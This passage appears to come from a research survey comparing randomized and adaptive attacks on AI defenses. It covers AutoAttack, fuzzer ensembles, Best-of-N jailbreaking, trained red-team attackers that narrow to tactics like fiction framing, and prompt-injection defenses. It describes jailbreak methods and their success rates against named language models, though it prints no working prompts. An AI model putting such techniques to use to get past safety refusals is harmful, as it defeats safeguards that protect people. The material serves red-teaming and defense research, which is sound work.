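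Pfister and colleagues calculated this afterwards from recorded sessions. The players never faced the limit, and some might have changed their approach if they had. The limit would also have cut off legitimate users. The researchers estimated how often this would happen using artificial sessions assembled from 60 harmless prompts written to look suspicious, so typical users would probably be cut off less often.

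A limit like this leaves attackers little chance to learn from failure. If the defense flags every failed attempt and ends the session at the third flag, a mixture that succeeds on 10 percent of attempts will succeed at least once in 27 percent of sessions. A single attack known to succeed on 30 percent of attempts would succeed at least once in 66 percent of sessions. Any advantage the mixture has over a learner here therefore comes from not needing feedback rather than from randomizing.

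### No direct comparison so far

No published experiment on AI systems seems to compare a randomized mixture with a learning attacker when both have the same attacks and number of attempts and the defense updates.

The closest evidence comes from network security. *Morshed* (2020) simulates a defender who learns which paths attackers take through a network and adjusts its security spending each round. The attackers included one that repeated the same paths, one that chose paths at random and one labeled adaptive. The adaptive attacker was the hardest to defend against. This is evidence against randomized mixtures in that setting, but dividing a security budget across a network is a very different problem from filtering prompts.

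*Self-Evolving Defense* also includes a rough comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks. Besides the two learning attackers, Le and colleagues tested a fixed set of adversarial prompts that earlier attack methods had produced. Once the defense was learning, the success rate of the fixed prompts fell from about 26 to 3 percent, well below the rates of both learning attackers. But the learning attackers had started from much higher success rates and could revise their prompts repeatedly for each request. The defense reduced all three success rates by similar proportions, between 82 and 88 percent.

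## Coverage: running many attacks compared with choosing one at random

Different attacks often break different targets, so an attacker who has several can break targets that the best single attack would miss. This advantage, called coverage, doesn't depend on surprising the defender and exists even when the defense never changes. A randomized mixture can benefit from both coverage and unpredictability, so a good result for a mixture could come from either or both.

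### Averages and unions

Let aᵢ(x) be 1 if attack i breaks target x and 0 if it doesn't, and let sᵢ be the share of all targets that attack i breaks. An attacker who makes one attempt per target, using attack i with probability pᵢ, breaks on average a share of

Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ.

The union of the attacks breaks every target on which at least one of them works, which is a share of

average over x of maxᵢ aᵢ(x).

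As shown earlier, the mixture can't do better than the best single attack. The union can't do worse.

Suppose there are three attacks and each breaks a different 30 percent of the targets. Running all three breaks 90 percent of the targets. Choosing one at random succeeds 30 percent of the time, whatever the probability of choosing each attack. An attacker who always uses the same attack also breaks 30 percent, and repeating it doesn't help because it fails on the same 70 percent each time.

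The gain depends on how much the attacks overlap. If all three broke the same 30 percent of targets, running them all would break only 30 percent. If each broke 30 percent independently, running them all would break 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent.

The union takes three attempts per target, but an attacker who stops at the first success needs only 2.1 on average. An attacker who draws attacks at random takes longer to cover the same targets because some draws repeat an attack that has already failed. After K draws with equal probabilities, this attacker has broken 90% × (1 − (2/3)^K) of the targets, which is 63% after three draws and 88% after ten.

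An attacker can improve coverage by learning which attack suits which target, breaking 90 percent of the targets with one attempt each. If the attacker learns only each attack's overall success rate, they may settle on one attack and stay at 30 percent.

### Telling coverage from unpredictability

Now suppose the defender can block one of the three attacks before each attempt. The defender knows the attacker's rule and sees which attacks the attacker has already used. The table shows the share of targets broken in three attempts per target.

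| Attacker's rule | No blocking | Defender blocks one attack before each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The same attack every time | 30% | 0% |
| All three in a fixed order | 90% | 0% |
| All three in a random order | 90% | 35% |
| Three independent random draws | 63% | 42% |

Without blocking, the order doesn't matter, and independent draws do worse than working through the list. When the defender can block attacks, a known order fails completely. A random order does better, but the defender can still work out the last attack by elimination. With independent draws, earlier attacks don't help the defender predict the next one. Its best plan is then to keep blocking the same attack, which still leaves 60 percent of the targets open to the other two.

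This suggests a test for real experiments. If the results would have been the same had the attacker announced every attack in advance, unpredictability can't explain them.

### AutoAttack

The best-known union of attacks in machine learning is AutoAttack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced it because researchers kept publishing defenses for image classifiers that later turned out to be weak. Many developers had tested their defenses with only one kind of attack, or with badly chosen settings. AutoAttack runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every classifier:

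- APGD-CE repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the classifier's usual training loss. It adjusts the size of its steps automatically.
- Targeted APGD-DLR searches in the same way but uses a different loss, and tries to push the image into each of nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake.
- Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help. It sees only the classifier's output scores.

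The attacks are fixed in that nobody tailors them to the defense. But each one uses the classifier's responses to improve the image step by step, so they are not simple attacks as defined earlier.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks makes the classifier misclassify it. The classifier's robust accuracy is the share of images that it still classifies correctly under attack. Croce and Hein tested 49 classifiers that had no random components. For 48 of them, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had published. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 points for eight.

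The published results can also be used to compare the union with a randomized mixture. The next table gives the robust accuracy of four CIFAR-10 classifiers, by Madry and colleagues, Wang and Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, and Pang and colleagues. Lower accuracy is better for the attacker. The column for a random attack is the average of the four attacks' results.

| Classifier's developers | Published figure | One of the four attacks at random | Best single attack | All four attacks |
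|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 47.0% | 46.7% | 44.3% | 44.0% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 48.8% | 29.1% | 26.9% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4% | 43.0% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 31.3% | 0% | 0% |

The union beats the best single attack by no more than 2.2 points here, and by less than one point on most of the other classifiers. The four attacks therefore break mostly the same images. The union helps mainly because it always includes an attack that works well on the given classifier. On the classifier from Xiao and colleagues, FAB broke no additional images, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79 to 20 percent. On the classifier from Pang and colleagues, APGD-CE left 89 percent of images correctly classified, but targeted APGD-DLR and FAB left none.

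APGD-CE can fail because its loss gives almost no guidance when a classifier is extremely confident. Croce and Hein showed this on another model by dividing its output scores by a constant, which left its decisions unchanged but made an attack using the same loss much more effective. The loss in APGD-DLR doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

The AutoAttack results support only the benefit of running many attacks. The classifiers stayed the same during the tests, and their developers could have read the attack code in advance. Choosing one of the four attacks at random would have been much worse than running all four, and usually worse than running targeted APGD-DLR alone.

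Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomized classifiers, and in seven the robust accuracy fell more than 10 points below the published figure. To handle the randomness, the APGD attacks averaged 20 calculations before each step rather than choosing among attacks at random.

### Attacks designed for one defense

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no fixed set of attacks can replace attacks designed for the specific defense. They broke 13 published defenses, nearly all of which had passed their developers' own adaptive tests. Some techniques worked on several defenses, but no single technique would have been enough for all 13.

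AutoAttack had been run on four of these defenses. It only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely, including the classifier from Xiao and colleagues, which still had an accuracy of 18.5 percent under AutoAttack. AutoAttack can't be applied directly to many of the other defenses, such as those that try to detect and reject altered images.

One of these detectors checks that small random changes to an image barely affect the classifier's answer and that a standard attack can change that answer within a few steps. Ordinary images usually pass both checks. To beat the detector, Tramèr and colleagues first made an altered image that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. Such an image passes the first check but tends to fail the second, because the attack needs too many steps to change the answer. They then used a binary search between this image and the original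 to find a version that passed both checks. This reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

The attack is short and uses well-known tools, but someone had to understand the two checks to think of it. Tramèr and colleagues state as an informal theorem that for any attack, somebody can build a weak defense that stops it. The same is true of a fixed set of attacks. A defense might hide the information that the gradient attacks need and happen to resist the other two, yet be easy to break another way.

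This is an argument for attackers who know the defense, not for those who adjust between queries. It also isn't an argument against unions in general, because a tailored attack can be added to the set once someone has written it. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack.

Researchers now use both approaches. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for this kind of robustness. By design, RobustBench excludes types of defenses that standard attacks test badly, such as randomized classifiers.

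Tailored attacks still find weaknesses that standard ones miss. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, including Croce, Hein, Tramèr and Carlini, tested a defense that combines a model's internal signals at several noisy image resolutions. The defense had resisted multiple state-of-the-art attacks, but they reduced its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62 to 11 percent using standard techniques for adaptive attacks. The 11 percent comes from a corrected version of the paper. The first version reported incorrect results because a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the defense was meant to handle.

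*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns against relying on ready-made attack implementations without validating them. A union offers some protection, since one faulty attack can't lower the union's result below that of the other attacks. But if the fault makes an attack look stronger than it is, as in the first version of the test by Zhang and colleagues, the union also counts the false successes.

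In 2020, before language models could write complex code, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that people would always have to design adaptive attacks by hand. The *AutoAdvExBench* benchmark (2025) measures whether language models can write working attacks against published defenses on their own. If they can, a red team could add tailored attacks to its set with much less human effort.

### Combining unlike fuzzers

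Software testers have also compared single methods with combinations. Fuzzing tests a program by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Many fuzzers randomly change existing inputs and keep any new input that reaches code earlier inputs did not.

*EnFuzz* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) combined six fuzzers chosen to be as different as possible in how they create inputs, which inputs they change and how they track the code they have reached. No single fuzzer was best on every program. AFLFast and FairFuzz, two improved versions of the fuzzer AFL, beat the original on 19 of 24 programs but lost on the other five.

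EnFuzz used the same computing resources as each fuzzer it was compared with, so its gains don't come from extra attempts. The table shows how much it outperformed each fuzzer on Google's test suite of real programs.

| Compared with | More unique bugs | More paths through the code | More code branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL | 76% | 42% | 16% |
| AFLFast | 140% | 61% | 18% |
| FairFuzz | 100% | 46% | 13% |
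| QSYM | 82% | 66% | 26% |
| libFuzzer | 67% | 30% | 20% |
| Radamsa | 94% | 44% | 15% |

In another test, on widely used projects that others had already fuzzed heavily, EnFuzz found 60 new vulnerabilities in 24 hours. None of the individual fuzzers found more than 35.

These gains come partly from combining the fuzzers' separate coverage and partly from the fuzzers in EnFuzz sharing useful inputs as they run. Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect of sharing with a small program that takes two inputs and crashes if one is a particular string and the other a particular number. One fuzzer is good at finding the string and the other at finding the number. Without sharing, each covers one of the program's four relevant paths, so together they cover two. With sharing, the second fuzzer can start from an input that already contains the string and add the number, and vice versa, so together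 they cover all four paths, including the two that crash.

For a red team, this would mean letting one attack method build on another's partial success. A mixture can't do that if it draws each attack without using the result of the previous one.

EnFuzz is good evidence that coverage and cooperation between methods help, but it doesn't test unpredictability, because the programs couldn't respond to the fuzzers and EnFuzz ran all its fuzzers instead of picking one at random.

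### Neural networks in fuzzing

*Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller, 2023) challenges sophisticated learners more directly. It tested fuzzers that train a neural network to predict which parts of a program an input will reach, then use the network to choose which bytes of the input to change. The developers of these fuzzers had reported large gains over ordinary fuzzers.

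Nicolae and colleagues ran six fuzzers on 23 programs for 24 hours per run, usually with 30 repetitions. The main comparison took more than 11 years of CPU time and 5.5 years of GPU time. AFL reached more code than Neuzz, the original neural fuzzer, on 20 of the 23 programs. AFL's successor, AFL++, performed best on ten programs, while Neuzz++, an improved neural fuzzer that Nicolae and colleagues built, performed best on only two.

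They found two main problems with the neural approach. The network predicted nearly the same coverage for every input and missed the rarely reached parts of the code, which a fuzzer most needs to find. Its training data also included only code that earlier inputs had reached, so the fuzzer couldn't target unreached code.

Neuzz's developers dispute the results in *When Revisiting is Wrong!* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2024). They say that the re-evaluation ran Neuzz in a slow mode and the other fuzzers in a fast one, trained Neuzz's network on unsuitable data, and left out some of its output. They also say that a bug made Neuzz crash early. After correcting these errors, they compared Neuzz with AFL on four programs, with five 24-hour runs each. On average, Neuzz reached more code on all four, by about 2 percent on curl, 10 percent on bloaty, 27 percent on libxml and 34 percent on freetype.

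The claim that Neuzz usually loses to AFL is therefore in doubt. But She and colleagues tested only four programs and did not include AFL++, so they haven't shown that Neuzz can compete with the best ordinary fuzzers. The slow mode, the crash and the missing output concern the modified copy of Neuzz, not the separately built Neuzz++, though the complaint about training data might apply to both.

Even if the original findings hold, they don't show that random attackers beat adaptive ones. AFL and AFL++ also use feedback, since they build on inputs that reached new code. Havoc-MAB, the fuzzer that came first on eight programs, also learns, using a bandit algorithm to choose its random changes. The findings suggest that an elaborate learning method can do worse than a simpler one, much as in the *Red-TTT* experiments, where repeated sampling beat two older attackers that learn. Unpredictability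 played no part here either, because the tested programs had no way to predict what any of the fuzzers would do.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Best-of-N jailbreaking (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) is the closest well-known example of a randomized mixture used against language models. The method repeatedly sends a model the same harmful request with random changes, such as scrambled letters, random capitals and altered characters, until the model gives a harmful answer or the attempts reach a limit of N. Each variation is a simple attack, and earlier failures don't influence the next one.

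The experiments used 159 harmful requests and models current in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6 percent of the requests when each was asked once, unchanged. The attack succeeded on 41 percent within 100 variations and 78 percent within 10,000. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 50 percent within 100 variations, which cost about $9, and 89 percent within 10,000.

Repetition explains only part of this. On three models, trying 500 random variations of each request succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as sending the plain request 500 times. The attack also worked when Hughes and colleagues set the models to be as consistent as possible, although its success rates fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points.

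Suppose one variation in ten works half the time and the rest never work. Each new variation then has a 5 percent chance of success, so trying 20 of them gives a 64 percent chance of at least one success. Picking one variation at random and sending it 20 times gives only about a 10 percent chance, because the attacker has probably picked one that never works. In general, trying new variations is at least as good as repeating one chosen at random. This advantage comes from coverage, and it exists even if the defender isn't predicting anything.

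When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted successful inputs at the normal setting, the inputs worked 30 percent of the time for text, 25 percent for images and 15 percent for audio. They also found no clear connection between the content of a request and the changes that worked on it, so an attacker can't learn much from one request about which changes to use for the next. But 30 percent is still far higher than the success rate of a typical new variation against a well-defended model, so reusing a successful prompt is a better way to get the same harmful answer again than trying new variations.

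Random variation worked much better when combined with a more deliberate attack. Hughes and colleagues used a search program to write an opening passage that made GPT-4o more likely to comply, then randomly varied the passage and the request together. This raised the final success rate from 86 to 97 percent. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they added a long series of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Reaching a 74 percent success rate then took 274 variations instead of about 6,000.

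Like the fuzzing results, these are evidence for the benefit of coverage, not of unpredictability. The models did not change between attempts, so an attacker who had published all 10,000 variations in advance would have done equally well. If the defense did respond to earlier attempts, the constant variation might help the attacker get past a filter that blocks exact copies of earlier prompts. But a filter that recognizes scrambled text in general could block nearly all the variations at once.

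### How success grows with more attempts

The earlier formula for repeated attempts at one target, 1 − (1 − p)^N, gives the wrong answer if p is an average over many targets and some are much harder than others. If pₓ is the chance that a random variation works on request x, the share of requests broken within N attempts is

average over x of 1 − (1 − pₓ)^N.

Suppose an attack has a 10 percent chance of success per attempt on half the requests and a 0.1 percent chance on the other half. The average is about 5 percent, which would give a 99 percent success rate within 100 attempts if it applied to every request. The actual rate is 55 percent, because the attack breaks nearly all the easy requests but less than a tenth of the hard ones.

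Hughes and colleagues found that success rates grew in a fairly regular way, which they described with a power law:

−log(success rate) = aN^(−b),

where a and b are constants for each model. They fitted this curve to the first 1,000 text variations and used it to predict the success rate after 10,000. The average error was 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models that the attack broke most often.

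In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that attack success doesn't follow a fixed power law. On one model, the exponent for the share of requests not yet broken rose from about 0.1 at two variations to more than 2 at several hundred, so the share shrank faster than a fixed exponent would predict. A forecast from a few attempts will therefore tend to underestimate what the attacker can achieve with many more, as Hughes and colleagues saw on some models.

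In Biroli's model, each request has its own basic difficulty, and each random variation adds an obstacle of random size. Five numbers describe how the difficulties and obstacles vary for a given language model. Biroli estimated these numbers from up to 100 variations per request and used them to predict the results for up to 10,000. On two language models, the prediction error was less than half that of an earlier method based on a power law.

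The evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, so it may not carry over to the much larger systems that Hughes and colleagues attacked. Most of the experiments also added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of changing its letters, though a smaller test with altered characters gave similar results. The judges were a bigger problem, because in a human check of one model's answers, only 14 percent of those the main automated judge flagged were harmful, compared with 79 percent for a stricter judge. Biroli repeated the analysis with the stricter judge, and the exponent still rose.

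With stricter judging, none of the 10,000 variations worked for as many as 43 of the 400 requests. More random variations might work for those requests, but a different kind of attack might work much sooner.

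## Why trained attackers narrow to a few tactics

An attacker that learns through training can use a smaller range of attacks as it improves, unlike a fixed set of attacks, whose range stays the same. Researchers who train language models to attack other models often find that the attackers end up repeating a few tactics. This narrowing can happen even while the attacks they neglect still work.

### How rewarding success reduces variety

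Many trained attackers learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. When the reward depends only on success, a round of training works roughly as follows.

1. The attacker writes a group of attacks, say 16, for one harmful request.
2. The target model answers each attack, and a judge gives it 1 for a success or 0 for a failure.
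3. Each attack gets a score: its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes attacks with positive scores more likely and attacks with negative scores less likely.
5. The updated attacker writes the next group.

If 4 of the 16 attacks succeed, each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one succeeds, it scores +3.87. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every score is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group.

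This calculation doesn't measure variety. Within a group, a successful attack that repeats another's trick scores the same as one that uses a new trick. If the successful attacks are more alike than the full set, training the attacker toward them makes its next set less varied.

Small differences in success can compound. Suppose an attacker uses two tactics equally often, and one succeeds 30 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. The better tactic then accounts for 60 percent of the successes. If the attacker copied the mix of tactics among its latest successes each round, the better tactic's share would reach 88 percent after five rounds and 98 percent after ten. The attacker's overall success rate would rise only from 25 percent to almost 30 percent.

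GRPO shifts the attacker in the same direction, though it doesn't copy the mix exactly. Against a fixed defense, always using the best attack gives the highest average success, so a reward for success alone encourages the attacker to drop all other attacks.

### Three attackers over 24 rounds

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, a November 2026 study by Chris Tava of Microsoft, examined where in this loop narrowing begins. The attacker was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the defender was a small Phi model. In each round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and its only reward was a classifier's verdict on whether each attack worked.

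The experiment had three versions. In the first, the defender never changed. In the second, the defender trained on successful attacks after every second round. The third was the same as the second, except that the attacker learned half as fast.

To measure variety after every round, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests. An encoder turned each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and Tava used these lists to calculate the average distance between attacks on the same request. Diversity retention is this average divided by the untrained attacker's average, so 0.5 means the attacks are half as far apart on average as they were before training.

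| | Frozen defender | Co-trained defender | Co-trained defender, slower attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retention after 12 rounds | 0.496 | 0.891 | 0.995 |
| Diversity retention after 24 rounds | 0.519 | 0.552 | 0.705 |
| Success rate per attack after 12 rounds | 61% | 50% | 16% |
| Success rate per attack after 24 rounds | 67% | 84% | 53% |
| Share of attacks with the most common opening, rounds 21–24 | 80–92% | 83–88% | 62–77% |

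The success rates for all three versions are measured against the original defender. The untrained attacker succeeded about 4 percent of the time, so the success rate rose a great deal as variety fell.

Attackers narrowed to a few tactics against both the frozen and the co-trained defender, but about six rounds later against the co-trained one. Narrowing therefore doesn't require a changing defender that blocks tactics until only a few still work. The attacker facing the frozen defender also learned faster, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. When between 40 and 50 percent of attacks were succeeding, average retention was 0.68 with the frozen defender and 0.93 with the co-trained one.

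The attacker can become effective before its tactics narrow. After eight rounds, the attacker with the co-trained defender could break 92 percent of the 26 requests within eight attempts, and its attacks were slightly more varied than at the start. After another 16 rounds, it could break all 26 within eight attempts, but its attacks had lost almost half their original variety. A red team that needs variety might do better to stop training early or keep earlier versions of the attacker.

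Three other measurements fit the mechanism described above. In every round, the successful attacks varied less than the full set, with 70 to 93 percent of its spread. Attacks that most resembled a success from the previous round succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than other attacks. Attacks with the most common four-word opening succeeded 5 to 16 points more often than those with other openings.

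Training the defender didn't noticeably reduce the advantage of attacks that resembled an earlier success. But each update was small, with about 12 training steps on at most 96 examples. Larger updates might have reduced the advantage.

Late in training, the attacker had almost stopped using other openings, even though attacks with them still worked about half the time against both the frozen and the co-trained defender. After the opening, attacks on the same request still shared few three-word phrases, so a red team that only checked for copied text could mistake them for a diverse set.

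### How far to trust the result

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that attackers narrowed in three co-trained runs with different random seeds. After 24 rounds, the attackers kept 60 to 64 percent of their original spread. The share of successes that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14 percent in the first three rounds to 63 percent in the last three.

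The runs narrowed in different ways. Fiction and hypotheticals made up 79 percent of the successes by the end of one run, but only 32 percent in another, where three other tactics also had substantial shares. The later study found that in one of these runs the mix of tactics became more even while attacks using the same tactic became more alike, a kind of narrowing that counting tactics would have missed.

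The comparison between frozen and co-trained defenders is less certain, because each version in the later study ran only once. The two versions were identical for the first two rounds, yet their retention already differed by 0.16. After 12 rounds the gap was much larger, at 0.395, and the frozen version's retention of 0.496 was well below that of all four runs with a co-trained defender and a full-speed attacker, which ranged from 0.70 to 0.89. Rounds 13 to 24 were planned after the earlier results were known.

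A single classifier judged every attack and no person checked its decisions, so the favored attacks may partly reflect the classifier's errors. The attacks also grew longer during training, which accounts for some of the measured loss of variety. Adjusted for length, final retention was 0.57 with the frozen defender, 0.68 with the co-trained one and 0.84 with the slower attacker.

The evidence fits the idea that rewarding success causes narrowing, but doesn't prove it, because neither study changed the reward to see whether narrowing would stop. In the three earlier runs, how overrepresented a tactic was among successful attacks hardly predicted whether the attacker would use it more in the next round.

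### Self-play

In self-play, one model learns by playing both attacker and defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with training an attacker alone against a fixed defender. A language model then sorted the resulting attacks using a list of 35 known tactics.

The attacker trained alone used one tactic for 86.3 percent of its attacks, while under self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30 percent. The effective number of tactics, which gives little weight to tactics the attacker rarely uses, was 1.9 for the attacker trained alone and 4.6 under self-play. The attacker trained alone often wrote about disinformation campaigns even when it started from unrelated requests. It still had a high success rate against its fixed defender.

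These results look more encouraging than Tava's, where the attacker with a co-trained defender ended up nearly as narrow as the one with a frozen defender. The setups differed, however. Liu and colleagues updated both roles continuously and used 26,000 starting requests instead of 96. Half of the 26,000 were harmless, and the attacker could also earn a reward by making the defender refuse one of those.

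The model also reasoned privately before writing each attack or reply. Without this reasoning, self-play produced the least varied attacks of all the methods compared, so a changing defender is not enough by itself to keep attacks varied.

Wen, He and colleagues (2026) train separate attacker and defender models in *MAGIC*. They argue that a shared model performs worse because the two goals pull its weights in opposite directions. Before reinforcement learning, they give the attacker examples of 20 rewriting strategies, and they report that it later combines strategies in new ways.

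### High scores and easy repairs

An attacker that relies on a few tactics can succeed often and still be easy to stop. Late in Tava's co-trained run, about 85 percent of the attacks used the same opening. Those attacks succeeded 62 percent of the time against the current defender, and the rest succeeded 52 percent of the time, for an overall rate of about 60 percent.

Suppose the defender then blocks every attack with that opening and nothing else. If the attacker doesn't change, its success rate drops to about 8 percent. An attacker that used the opening in only 20 percent of its attacks would have succeeded 54 percent of the time before the repair and 42 percent after it. Narrowing therefore raises the attacker's success rate by about 6 points against the old defense and lowers it by about 34 points against the repaired one.

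In game-theoretic terms, the narrowed attacker plays close to a pure strategy, and the more varied one plays a mixture. The example favors the mixture because it assumes that the attacks with other openings don't share the repaired weakness. An attacker that could keep training might also recover by rewording its opening.

A narrowed attacker is also a poor test, because its many successes may all come from the same weakness.

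In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to resist prompt injections, using standard attacks and new ones from an attacker rewarded only for success. The new attacks were concentrated on two templates. After training, the success rate of one attack family the model hadn't trained on rose from 25.7 to 30.7 percent.

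That rise could be due to chance, since the tests used at most 420 cases. Training on the narrowed set did help overall, as the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3 to 19.6 percent. But an adaptive search attack still succeeded 40 percent of the time, down from 57.5 percent, and the share of ordinary tasks the model completed with no attack present fell from 61.9 to 49.5 percent.

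*Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests that narrow training attacks may also explain why its co-trained defenders improved more on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, than on a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online. Its best defender cut the attack success rate from 18.8 to 4.7 percent on HarmBench, but only from 39.3 to 24 percent on the shared jailbreaks.

More varied attacks don't always produce a stronger defender, though. Liu and colleagues got their least varied attacks from self-play without private reasoning. But a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way gave harmful answers to 30.8 percent of the disguised harmful requests in one benchmark, compared with 51.4 percent for the same model trained on a fixed set of attacks.

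### Retraining the defender and resetting the attacker

In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) try to prevent narrowing by training the target model at regular intervals to refuse the successful prompts found so far, so that the attacker is no longer rewarded for them. They then reset the attacker to its original weights to remove its learned preference for earlier tactics. They pool the prompts from every round, so the collection can be varied even if each attacker is narrow.

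Active Attacks adds this procedure to GFlowNets, a training method meant to find many good answers instead of only the best one. The paper compares the combined method with GFlowNets alone by training target models to refuse 1,024 prompts from each method, then attacking each target with the other method's prompts. Prompts from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28 percent of the time against the target trained on GFlowNet prompts, while GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.07 percent of the time against the target trained on Active Attacks prompts.

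Targets trained with Active Attacks blocked 99.7 percent of attacks on average, compared with 91.0 percent for those trained with GFlowNets alone. These averages cover four target models and attacks from all the methods in the study. Active Attacks added only about 6 percent to the training time. Prompt variety stopped increasing after about five rounds.

The reset may partly explain why this worked better than the co-training in Tava's experiment, where the attacker kept what it had learned from round to round. But Yun and colleagues mainly measured variety across categories of harm, such as privacy, violence and hate. An attacker can vary its subjects without varying its tactics, because the two can change separately. The aggressive learner in *Adaptive Instruction Composition*, for example, narrowed its requests but hardly narrowed its tactics.

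### Rewarding variety

Rewarding the attacker for varied prompts is a more direct remedy, but the result depends on how the reward measures variety. Yun and colleagues also tested an attacker with a bonus for prompts whose embeddings differed from those of its other prompts. Its prompts were fairly varied by that measure, but most still fell into a few categories of harm.

Making the attacker's word choice more random doesn't prevent the narrowing either. *Learning to Attack and Defend* tested a bonus for randomness in the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of each attack. Average embedding distance, a measure of variety, rose only from 0.30 to 0.34, and the success rate fell from 84 to 73 percent. The ordinary attacker nearly always claimed to be writing a thriller or crime novel. The attacker trained with the bonus also mentioned documentaries, screenplays and training courses,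 but it still hid the request inside a harmless creative or professional project. A larger bonus made the attacks incoherent, and another method of controlling randomness changed neither variety nor the success rate.

He et al. reward variety in tactics. A language model describes how each attack works, and the system compares the description with a dictionary of known tactics. The attacker receives a higher reward when the tactics in the dictionary describe its attack poorly. Every 50 training steps, the system adds new tactics from successful attacks to the dictionary, so they no longer count as novel.

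To test the diversity reward, they trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each 50-step phase and then tested it against an attack family it hadn't seen. With the reward, this family's success rate fell from 50 percent after the first phase to 20 percent after the fifth. Without the reward, the rate rose from 20 to 25 percent. The trends favor the diversity reward, but the two runs started 30 points apart and finished only 5 points apart.

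Against the complete defense, six adaptive attacks had average success rates below 4 percent on two models. The defense also trains the model to check each action against the user's request, which probably matters more than the diversity reward. In a separate test without that reward, adding this kind of reasoning cut the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks from 19.6 to 4.2 percent.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* proposes another remedy, giving the attacker several different sets of instructions during training, but does not test it. If each set called for a different tactic and the set were chosen at random, the attacker could learn to use each tactic well without controlling how often it used each one. This would combine a trained attacker with a randomized mixture.

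## How well people and language models randomize

A randomized mixture protects an attacker only if the defender can't predict the draws. The attacker therefore has to choose the right probabilities and make choices that follow them without a pattern.

Choosing attacks predictably can lower an attacker's guaranteed success rate much more than using the wrong probabilities. In the earlier example with two attacks and two settings, replacing the best mixture with a fair coin lowers that rate by less than 2 percentage points, while keeping the best probabilities but letting the defender predict each attack lowers it by more than 22.

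### Card players, tennis players and penalty takers

In a 1987 experiment by Barry O'Neill, 25 pairs of people each played a card game 105 times for a nickel a round. The best strategy was to play the Joker 40 percent of the time and each of three number cards 20 percent of the time. Players used the Joker 39 percent of the time on average, but individual rates ranged from 16 to 72 percent. Chance alone would rarely have moved a player following the best strategy more than 10 points from 40 percent.

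The order of their choices was also predictable. Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, reanalyzed the data and found strong evidence that players' choices depended on their own earlier ones. Several players also reacted to their opponents' past moves. Brown and Rosenthal found no sign that players came closer to the best strategy with experience.

Professional athletes randomize better. Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, studied first serves in ten major tennis matches. If both players mix correctly, a server should win equally often when serving to the left and to the right. They tested this separately for each server and each side of the court, and the two win rates differed significantly in only one of the 40 tests. But the players still changed direction too often for the order of their serves to be random. When Walker and Wooders applied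 the same test for random order to O'Neill's card players, 15 of the 50 failed, 13 of them by switching too often.

Some of the switching in tennis may be good play, since a receiver might find it easier to return a serve that lands where the last one did. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) later examined nearly half a million serves. Men's win rates fit the theory very closely and women's somewhat less so, and higher-ranked players came closer to it than lower-ranked ones. In soccer, *Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) found that penalty takers passed both tests, since they scored equally often with each option and their choices didn't depend on earlier ones.

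A red teamer who picks attacks "at random" probably resembles the card players more than the penalty takers. If the red teamer switches between stories and Base64 requests on 60 percent of attempts, a defender who always expects a switch will guess right 60 percent of the time. In the filter example, this lowers the attacker's success rate from 50 to 40 percent.

### Language models given the probabilities

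Language models choose each word partly at random, so they might be good at playing a mixed strategy. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested this on six models. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning have downloadable weights. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash are commercial models, none of them its developer's strongest.

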